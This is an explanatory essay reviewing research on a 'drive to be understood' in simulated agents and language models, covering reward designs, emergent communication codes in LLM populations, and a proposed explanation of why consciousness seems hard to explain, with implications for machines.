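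In the simulation, positions on the circle run from 0 to 1. At each step an agent moves 0.05 left or right, or stays still, so a full circuit takes 20 steps. The shadow is 0.2 away, or four steps, and an episode lasts 100 steps. An agent receives its position, its last action and reward, and whether it has just crossed something, but not what it crossed. Earlier simulations had rewarded agents for being near each other, which requires a program that already knows where the other agent is. Fernando and colleagues wanted rewards that an agent could work out from its own actions and sensations.

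They modelled the drive to understand as curiosity. A small network predicts whether the next step will bring a crossing, with confidence p. The reward r is:

r = 1 − p after a correct prediction

r = pⁿ after an error

Suppose, for illustration, that n is 4. A correct prediction earns the agent 0.4 at 60 per cent confidence and 0.1 at 90 per cent. An error earns it 0.13 at 60 per cent confidence and 0.66 at 90 per cent. The reward is therefore highest where the predictor is overconfident. When the predictor is 90 per cent confident, the agent earns an average of 0.16 per step if the predictor is right nine times in ten, and 0.38 if it is right only half the time.

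The authors tried three versions of the drive to be understood. The first rewards imitation in both directions. The program splits an agent's last ten steps in half. The agent earns a reward if it produces a pattern of crossings by moving and then feels the same pattern while keeping still, as it would if the other agent had copied it. It also earns a reward for feeling a pattern while still and then reproducing it.

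The second version rewards influence (affecting the other agent's behaviour) and impressionability (being affected by it). It measures both with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent's actions have no bearing on what it feels next, the mutual information is zero. If an earlier pattern has two equally likely forms, and each always leads to a different later pattern, it is one bit. The program compares the crossings in the first two steps of each four-step chunk with those in the last two. For influence, the agent acts and then waits, and for impressionability it does the reverse.

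For each direction, the program calculates the mutual information over the latest 20 chunks and subtracts the mutual information over the first 15 of them. If all 20 gave 0.5 bits and the first 15 gave 0.4, the reward would be 0.1. Agents therefore receive the most reward while the mutual information between them is rising, and a routine that never changed would soon receive little.

The third version keeps this reward but adds a delay of two steps between sensing and acting. An agent can therefore match the other in less than two steps only by anticipating it. The paper compares this to finishing someone's sentence, which shows the speaker that the listener knew what was coming.

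### What the agents learned

The team averaged the results for each reward over five runs. With curiosity alone, the agents strongly favoured each other only briefly, early in training. They learned to leave and revisit objects of any kind. With each of the social rewards, they spent more time with each other than with shadows or fixed objects. Imitation led to rigid, repetitive exchanges, while influence and impressionability led to more varied ones. With the delay, the agents travelled around the circle together, stopping now and then and catching up.

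The curiosity result counts against other researchers' suggestion that a partner's capacity to surprise is enough to make it attractive. It does not rule out every form of curiosity, because this reward favours confident mistakes, which an agent can make anywhere. The social results are less surprising. A fixed object cannot imitate or respond, so it offers no social reward, and a preference for the other agent almost follows from the definition of the reward. The experiment's main contribution is to show that agents can find each other without any signal that identifies the other agent.

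The authors then removed impressionability and rewarded only influence. They were surprised to find that the agents spent as much time together as before. The agents took turns influencing each other, because when one influenced the other, the two were close enough for the other to influence it back.

Impressionability did matter in a task where only one agent could earn points. At the start of each episode, this agent received a signal showing which half of the circle its partner should be in. It gained a point for each step the partner spent there and lost a point for each step in the other half. Without social rewards, the partner did not cooperate. With both influence and impressionability, the first agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half, in effect rewarding it with interaction. Removing impressionability lowered performance and reduced the time the agents spent together.

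In their summary of the June paper, Fernando and colleagues wrote that avatars "wish to spend time with each other" when motivated both to influence and to be influenced. They did not mention that the motivation to influence had produced the same preference on its own. The summary implies that avatars seek company only if they are also rewarded for being influenced, but the experiments support the need for this second reward only in the unequal task. Even in that task, the guiding agent received the points. This leaves open why evolution would favour impressionable individuals, who might be easy to exploit.

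Fernando and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Each agent learned to deal with one partner, and they do not expect its behaviour to work with others.
- They call the mutual-information calculation "somewhat contrived". They chose by hand which events count, and a response has to come almost at once, although people are happy when someone imitates them much later.
- The agents start out able to tell which sensations they caused themselves, and the rewards miss events that take two, such as contact that continues while one agent moves.
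- They did not test partners that calculate their rewards differently, which would be a natural way to model their April account of autism.

The circle also contains nothing for the agents to communicate about. The authors regard a preference for interaction as necessary but not sufficient evidence of the drive. A much harder test is whether agents with such rewards would invent symbols for other things in the world.

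### Language models and the missing motive

Fernando and colleagues think that language models lack the drive to be understood. They wrote that a model trained to predict the next word can pass on a language, but would not reinvent one if it had never seen language data. In their view, ChatGPT may understand language but not "want to be understood enough" to invent a new one. They are predicting what models will do and attributing it to a missing motive. Later experiments have tested whether models can invent shared codes, but they provide less evidence about motive.

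In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each game, two agents each chose one of ten letters, remembering only their own last five games. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a population, but with three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth model took longer.

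Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating material about such games from their training data. When asked, most models identified the game as a coordination game and recommended sticking with a choice that had worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this recommendation assumed a single partner. If every pair had stuck with its first match, different pairs would have kept different letters and no common convention would have formed. This is a good defence of the claim that the convention arose from the interactions. But the wish to coordinate did not arise from them, because the prompt told each agent to maximise its points and the experimenters decided what earned points.

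The agents in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) came closer to inventing a language. One agent could see the symptoms of an imaginary alien, and another had the instructions for treating it. When they had 2,000 characters for messages, they wrote in English. When they had only 150 and could discuss their performance between rounds, agents based on leading commercial models developed codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The agents could combine parts of a code in new ways, and newcomers could learn a code by watching others use it.

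So language models can invent codes when they have a reason to. These agents started with English, so the result does not show what a model without language data would do. It is also consistent with the models having no motive of their own to invent a code, since they moved away from English only when the task made English a disadvantage. Removing the task would not fully reveal the models' own goals, either. In *TerraLingua* (2026), the default prompt gives agents "no set goal", but lists options such as exploring, cooperating and fighting. Even without such a prompt, training has shaped what a model tends to do.

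### Whether a reward is a goal

In June, Fernando and colleagues suggested that engineers could give a network a motive to be understood by rewarding it for expressing its internal state in a form that people can read. They hoped such work could give language models an "intrinsic social drive". As evidence, they cited networks that must pass their reasoning through a layer of human-labelled concepts. Such networks show that training can make a machine easier to understand, but not that the machine wants to be understood.

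The authors often write that their agents "want" things, but they do not argue that a programmed reward amounts to a genuine goal. The agents' rewards are a form of intrinsic motivation, which, as *Agent-centric learning* (2025) points out, still works by adding to or replacing an external reward signal. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires more, counting an agent as fully autonomous only if its standards of success arise from its own organisation, and concludes that nobody has yet achieved this. An animal that finds no food dies, so food matters to it whatever anyone else wants, whereas the agents on the circle lose only reward if they never meet.

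The fact that programmers wrote the reward does not show that the agents lack goals of their own. On the authors' theory, evolution produced the human drive to be understood, and that drive is still a person's own. A better test is whether the agents try other methods when the usual one fails. People who want to be understood try other words, then gestures, then perhaps a drawing. The agents on the circle would probably fail this test, since the authors do not expect the agents' behaviour to work even with a new partner. Training seems to have given them a habit that suits one partner, not a goal they can pursue in different ways.

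Language models do better. In the study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, newcomer agents often asked what an unfamiliar code meant, although the researchers had not prompted them to. The agents seemed to pursue understanding flexibly, but they needed to understand the code to treat the alien, so their questions do not show that they valued understanding for its own sake.

If engineers build such a drive, its effects will depend largely on whether the machine is trying to reach people or other machines. The June proposal rewards codes that people can read, whereas the April rewards require only a response from the other agent. The agents in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' work had no incentive to hide anything, yet they developed codes that most people would struggle to read. A drive to be understood by other machines could therefore make machines harder for people to understand.

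## Why consciousness seems hard to explain, and what this means for machines, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, two months after proposing the drive to be understood, Fernando and colleagues used it to explain why consciousness puzzles people. They argued that people want others to understand their experience completely, and that words can never convey all of it. In their view, this frustration makes consciousness seem impossible to explain.

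In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) separates two problems. The hard problem is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as explaining memory or speech, which only require finding a mechanism that performs the function. He argues that even if scientists found every such mechanism, they could still ask why this activity feels like anything. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. It counts as an easy problem because saying "consciousness is hard to explain" is a behaviour. Chalmers wants a solution that does not mention consciousness, because otherwise nobody could complete it without also solving the hard problem.

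The hard problem is about phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to see red. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes this from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action.

### A rival explanation

Fernando and colleagues were responding to *Bayesing Qualia* (Clark, Friston and Wilkinson, 2019), which treats the brain as a hierarchy of guesses about the world. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and corrects itself when the prediction fails. States such as "red" and "pain" are in the middle of the hierarchy. The brain treats them as especially certain, because an animal that stopped to question the red of a predator's beak might not survive. But people can be certain of such a state without knowing what caused it. They can be sure of what they see in a fountain and still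 wonder whether the liquid is water or vodka, or whether they are dreaming. A sophisticated creature notices that the middle-level state stays the same while its explanations for it change. It comes to regard the state as something special and separate from the world, and grows more puzzled as it does so.

Schlicht and Dołęga (2021), in *You can't always get what you want*, ask why the middle levels should matter so much when every level depends on the ones above and below, and what certainty has to do with feeling. Fernando and colleagues object that the account leaves out other people. They say that even calling a beak "red" relies on a shared convention, because languages divide up the colours differently. This argument confuses the state with its name, since an animal can flee from a red beak without a word for red. Their better point is that people report their puzzlement to one another,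 and a theory of a single brain does not explain why anyone wants to do so.

### The argument from the drive to be understood

Their own argument has five steps:

1. Humans have an inborn drive to have their inner states understood.
2. This drive led them to invent public symbols, such as mime, art and language.
3. Public symbols make access consciousness possible.
4. These symbols carry far less information than experience does.
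5. The drive makes people expect an explanation of experience to convey the experience itself, so every explanation disappoints them.

An explanation normally succeeds when its audience grasps a pattern. No one expects an explanation of digestion to digest food, for example. Fernando and colleagues think people abandon this standard when explaining experience because they long for a perfect union with another mind.

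The idea that a description loses information goes back to Fernando's early work on complex systems. McGregor and Fernando (2005), in *Levels of Description*, studied how a higher-level description of a changing system relates to a more detailed one. Moving to a higher level always loses information, but McGregor and Fernando also required a good higher-level description to be predictable in its own terms. Temperature and pressure, for example, leave out the position of every molecule in a gas, yet engineers can predict a great deal from them. Nobody finds this loss disturbing. The June argument therefore cannot rest on lost information alone, and needs the drive to explain why people mind the loss in this case.

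The claim that symbols make access consciousness possible is the weakest of the five. Fernando and colleagues support it with Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy who reached eleven without a language. Joseph could not grasp what a question was, had no sense of the past and took everything literally. They conclude that people without public symbols cannot reflect on their own experience. But Joseph could draw, and he learned to play tic-tac-toe, so what he saw was available to guide his actions and at least some of his reasoning, which meets the definition of access consciousness. The paper also attributes to him a later memory of the animals, houses and fields he had seen before he had words for them. If that is right, language gave him a way to report memories he already had.

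The rest of the evidence also suggests that symbols extend access without creating it. Children solve problems less well when experimenters stop them from talking to themselves, and adults can keep track of more with a pen and paper. Monkeys have no such symbols, but they opt out of a memory test when they are unsure of the answer. The argument does not depend on this step, because people could have had access consciousness all along and still feel frustrated by how little of their experience they can put into words.

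### How much words leave out

Fernando and colleagues compare the eye with the printed page to show how much is lost. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each firing about ten times a second, which gives roughly 10 million bits a second if each spike counts as one bit. Adults read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. At six characters per word and eight bits per character, that is about 190 bits a second. Fernando and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude lower, which would be a factor of 100, but their figures give a factor of about 50,000.

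Even this factor may be too low, because English is so predictable that each letter carries much less than eight bits. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people's behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, which would raise the factor to a million.

None of these figures measures experience, so a larger gap doesn't help the argument. Nobody knows how much of the information carried by the optic nerve a person experiences. A slow channel can also carry a large message if it has enough time. At 190 bits a second, someone could read a record of one second of optic-nerve activity in about 15 hours, but would still not know what the scene looked like to the person who saw it.

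Very simple experiences raise the same difficulty. According to the paper, the experience of an English breakfast contains more information than the whole lexicon could encode. A computer can specify any of about 16 million colours with 24 bits, half of what the paper allows for a single word, but the experience of a plain red screen seems just as hard to explain as the experience of the breakfast.

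They have a better argument that does not depend on rates. They draw on theories in which seeing consists partly of skilled movement, such as shifting the eyes and head and registering how the sensations change. Describing these movements is not performing them, just as reading a book about cycling does not teach someone to balance. This would explain why no description, however long, can reproduce an experience.

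The argument also assumes that people experience more than they can report, which is disputed. Block defends the assumption with experiments in which people glimpse a display and can then report only a few of the items. They can usually report whichever items a cue picks out, if it comes soon enough. Block concludes that they experienced the whole display. The psychologist Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reply that no experiment could confirm an experience to which the person had no access. People may also have stored the details without experiencing them.

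Brain recordings have not settled the matter. Schlicht and Dołęga describe an experiment in which Frässle and colleagues worked out what people were seeing from involuntary eye movements and pupil changes instead of asking them. Most of the activity usually found at the front of the brain when people report what they see was missing. This suggests that the missing activity has more to do with reporting an experience than with having it. But the eye movements are reflexes, so some of the activity that remained may have been unconscious.

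A weaker version of the argument would hold even if Cohen and Dennett are right. People can pick out a shade of red on a chart without having a word for it, so they have access to more than they can name, which is enough to make experience hard to put into words.

### What the theory explains

A solution to the meta-problem has to explain more than a general sense of frustration. Fernando and colleagues list six intuitions from Chalmers's work:

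- Consciousness is hard to explain.
- It is non-physical.
- It gives people special first-person knowledge.
- Other people's consciousness is hard to know.
- One person might experience green where another experiences red.
- Consciousness makes life worth living.

The theory best explains doubts about other people's experiences. If two people share only the word "red", each may well wonder whether the other has the same experience. The theory is less able to explain first-person knowledge. The usual example is Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people feel that she would learn something on first seeing red. Mary already has all the physical information, so a lack of bandwidth cannot explain why she didn't already know it. The drive might also explain why being understood makes life worth living, but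 people value many pleasures that they never mention.

The theory has the most trouble explaining why consciousness seems non-physical, which Chalmers regards as one of the central intuitions. A description can leave out a great deal without making its subject seem non-physical. Chalmers raises a similar objection to theories that attribute such intuitions to people's inability to observe their own brain processes. He points out that a computer's processes do not seem non-physical, even to someone who has no idea how the computer carries them out.

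Fernando and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they discuss zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. They suggest that zombies are easy to imagine because everyone has been frightened by someone who was present but did not respond, like the caregiver in the still-face experiment. They also point to Capgras syndrome, in which patients recognise a relative's face but feel none of the usual familiarity, and conclude that the relative is an impostor. Neither case is much like a zombie, because the caregiver's behaviour is obviously abnormal and Capgras patients believe they are facing the wrong person, not someone without experience. Depersonalisation is a closer match, because people with it describe themselves as robotic or numb. It might explain how someone could imagine a body without feelings, but not why so many people who have never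 had the condition find the idea plausible.

Many other things are too rich for words. People struggle to describe a face or a storm, or to tell a child how to ride a bicycle, but they do not conclude that any of these is non-physical. One possible reply is that the drive concerns inner states. Someone who fails to describe a storm can take a friend to see the next one, but nobody can do that with an experience. This is reasonable, but it makes privacy the source of the puzzle instead of richness.

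The June account does offer an explanation for why beliefs seem less mysterious than sensations, which several rival theories struggle to explain. Chalmers repeatedly raises this question, noting that people know both directly and cannot observe the brain processes behind either. On the June account, a sentence can express almost all of the belief that Paris is in France, so there is little to be frustrated about.

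The theory would be more convincing if people who wish more strongly to be understood also found consciousness more puzzling. Researchers could test this with questionnaires, although Chalmers notes that psychologists have done surprisingly little work on the central intuitions. Fernando and colleagues rely instead on stories from many cultures about a lost or longed-for union, such as the Tower of Babel. These stories show that people dream of understanding one another perfectly, but not that this wish makes the mind seem non-physical.

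### Is consciousness an illusion?

Illusionists believe that introspection misleads people into thinking they have phenomenal consciousness. One of them, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2019), argues that if researchers could explain all of people's intuitions about consciousness without mentioning consciousness, they would have solved the meta-problem and nothing would be left to explain.

Fernando and colleagues seem undecided about whether there is an explanatory gap. They reject Dennett's view that judging something to be pink is all there is to experiencing it as pink. But they borrow the illusionist idea that introspection gives people only crude stand-ins for experience, which social pressure leads them to treat as complete. They write that the gap "would collapse" if people could truly feel what they understand about the nature of explanation. Elsewhere they concede that a story about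 human motives "neither proves nor disproves" that there is a gap, and that they have not explained why physical systems have experiences at all.

The concession is right, and it undermines the claim about collapse. If physical facts leave experience unexplained, people cannot close the gap by changing what they expect from an explanation. The paper also says that nobody can experience pink without being able to judge that something is pink. If that ability depends on public symbols, Joseph could not have experienced pink before he learned to sign, and nothing in his story suggests this.

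The paper makes most sense if experience is real and rich, and the drive explains only why people keep asking about it. But then the richness of conscious experience is part of the explanation, so the theory does not give Chalmers the kind of solution he wanted. The paper could refer to brain signals instead, as it does with the optic nerve, but it would then have to show which signals people find impossible to put into words.

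White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help with the hard problem. He argues that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain in its own way why people are puzzled, and that there is no way to decide which explanation is correct. The drive to be understood fits this pattern, since people could have it whether or not illusionism is true.

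### What this means for machines

Fernando and colleagues also cite interpretability research as support. This field tries to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable to people. They write that its results "empirically vindicate" their claim that engineers can turn a drive to be understood into a training objective, but only some of the methods they cite involve anything like such an objective.

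Testing with Concept Activation Vectors measures how strongly a concept chosen by a person affects a trained network's predictions. The authors suggest turning this measure into a reward, which the method itself does not do. They also cite Anthropic's work on dictionary learning as an example of pressure on a model to make itself understandable. But in that work, researchers trained a separate network to sort a finished model's activity into recognisable features, without changing the model.

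Concept-bottleneck models, which have a layer of human-labelled concepts, are a better example because their training penalises wrong predictions in that layer. The best examples are two systems of communicating agents. The authors describe one as rewarding agents when a listener can work out the speaker's goal, and the other as shaping messages so that a partner can reconstruct their content.

These systems give little support to the theory of consciousness, which is about creatures that invent symbols for experiences nobody has named. In a concept-bottleneck model, by contrast, people choose the concepts in advance. None of this research tests whether a network that compresses its inner states becomes puzzled by what the compression leaves out.

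The authors propose rewarding future systems based on the mutual information between a network's private state and a public representation that people can decode. The network would still have to do its main task well. The authors hope that with this reward, language models could develop new ways of communicating without games designed for the purpose.

In the June paper they do not say whether such a machine could be conscious, but they equate conscious awareness with striving to make one's agency understood, by oneself and by other people. Taken literally, this means that any machine that strives to be understood is consciously aware. That might include the simple agents on a circle from their April experiments, if those agents' rewards amount to striving, but the authors never suggest that the agents were conscious.

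Their theory has implications for machines, though these are inferences and not their own claims. Access consciousness is defined by how information can be used, so a machine could have it by putting its internal states into a public code and using that code to reason and act. Language models already do something similar when they write out their reasoning, although what they write may not match what happens inside them. The theory links phenomenal consciousness to the rich, fast exchange between sensing and moving, which a model trained only on text does not have. Such a model would have the symbols without most of the experience they are supposed to compress. A robot with rich senses and a drive to be understood would be a more likely candidate for phenomenal consciousness.

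The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose article on conscious AI has drawn about 50 published commentaries, doubts that even such a robot would be conscious. According to Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, he thinks consciousness may depend on features of living things such as metabolism and self-regulation. On that view, a robot could badly want to be understood and still feel nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will be able to tell whether a machine is conscious, because he expects some AI systems to count as conscious under some leading theories but not others, with no good way to decide which theories are right.

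The June theory suggests an experiment. If it is correct, a robot that wants to be understood, but can express only a small part of what it senses, should come to find its own states hard to explain. Its training would have to exclude everything people have written about consciousness, or it might simply repeat their puzzlement. Success would support the theory as an answer to the meta-problem but would not show that the robot was conscious. Chalmers describes a simple program, built by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris, whose reports resembled human ones in some respects. Most people would deny that it was conscious, and he advises caution about treating a machine's puzzlement as evidence of experience.
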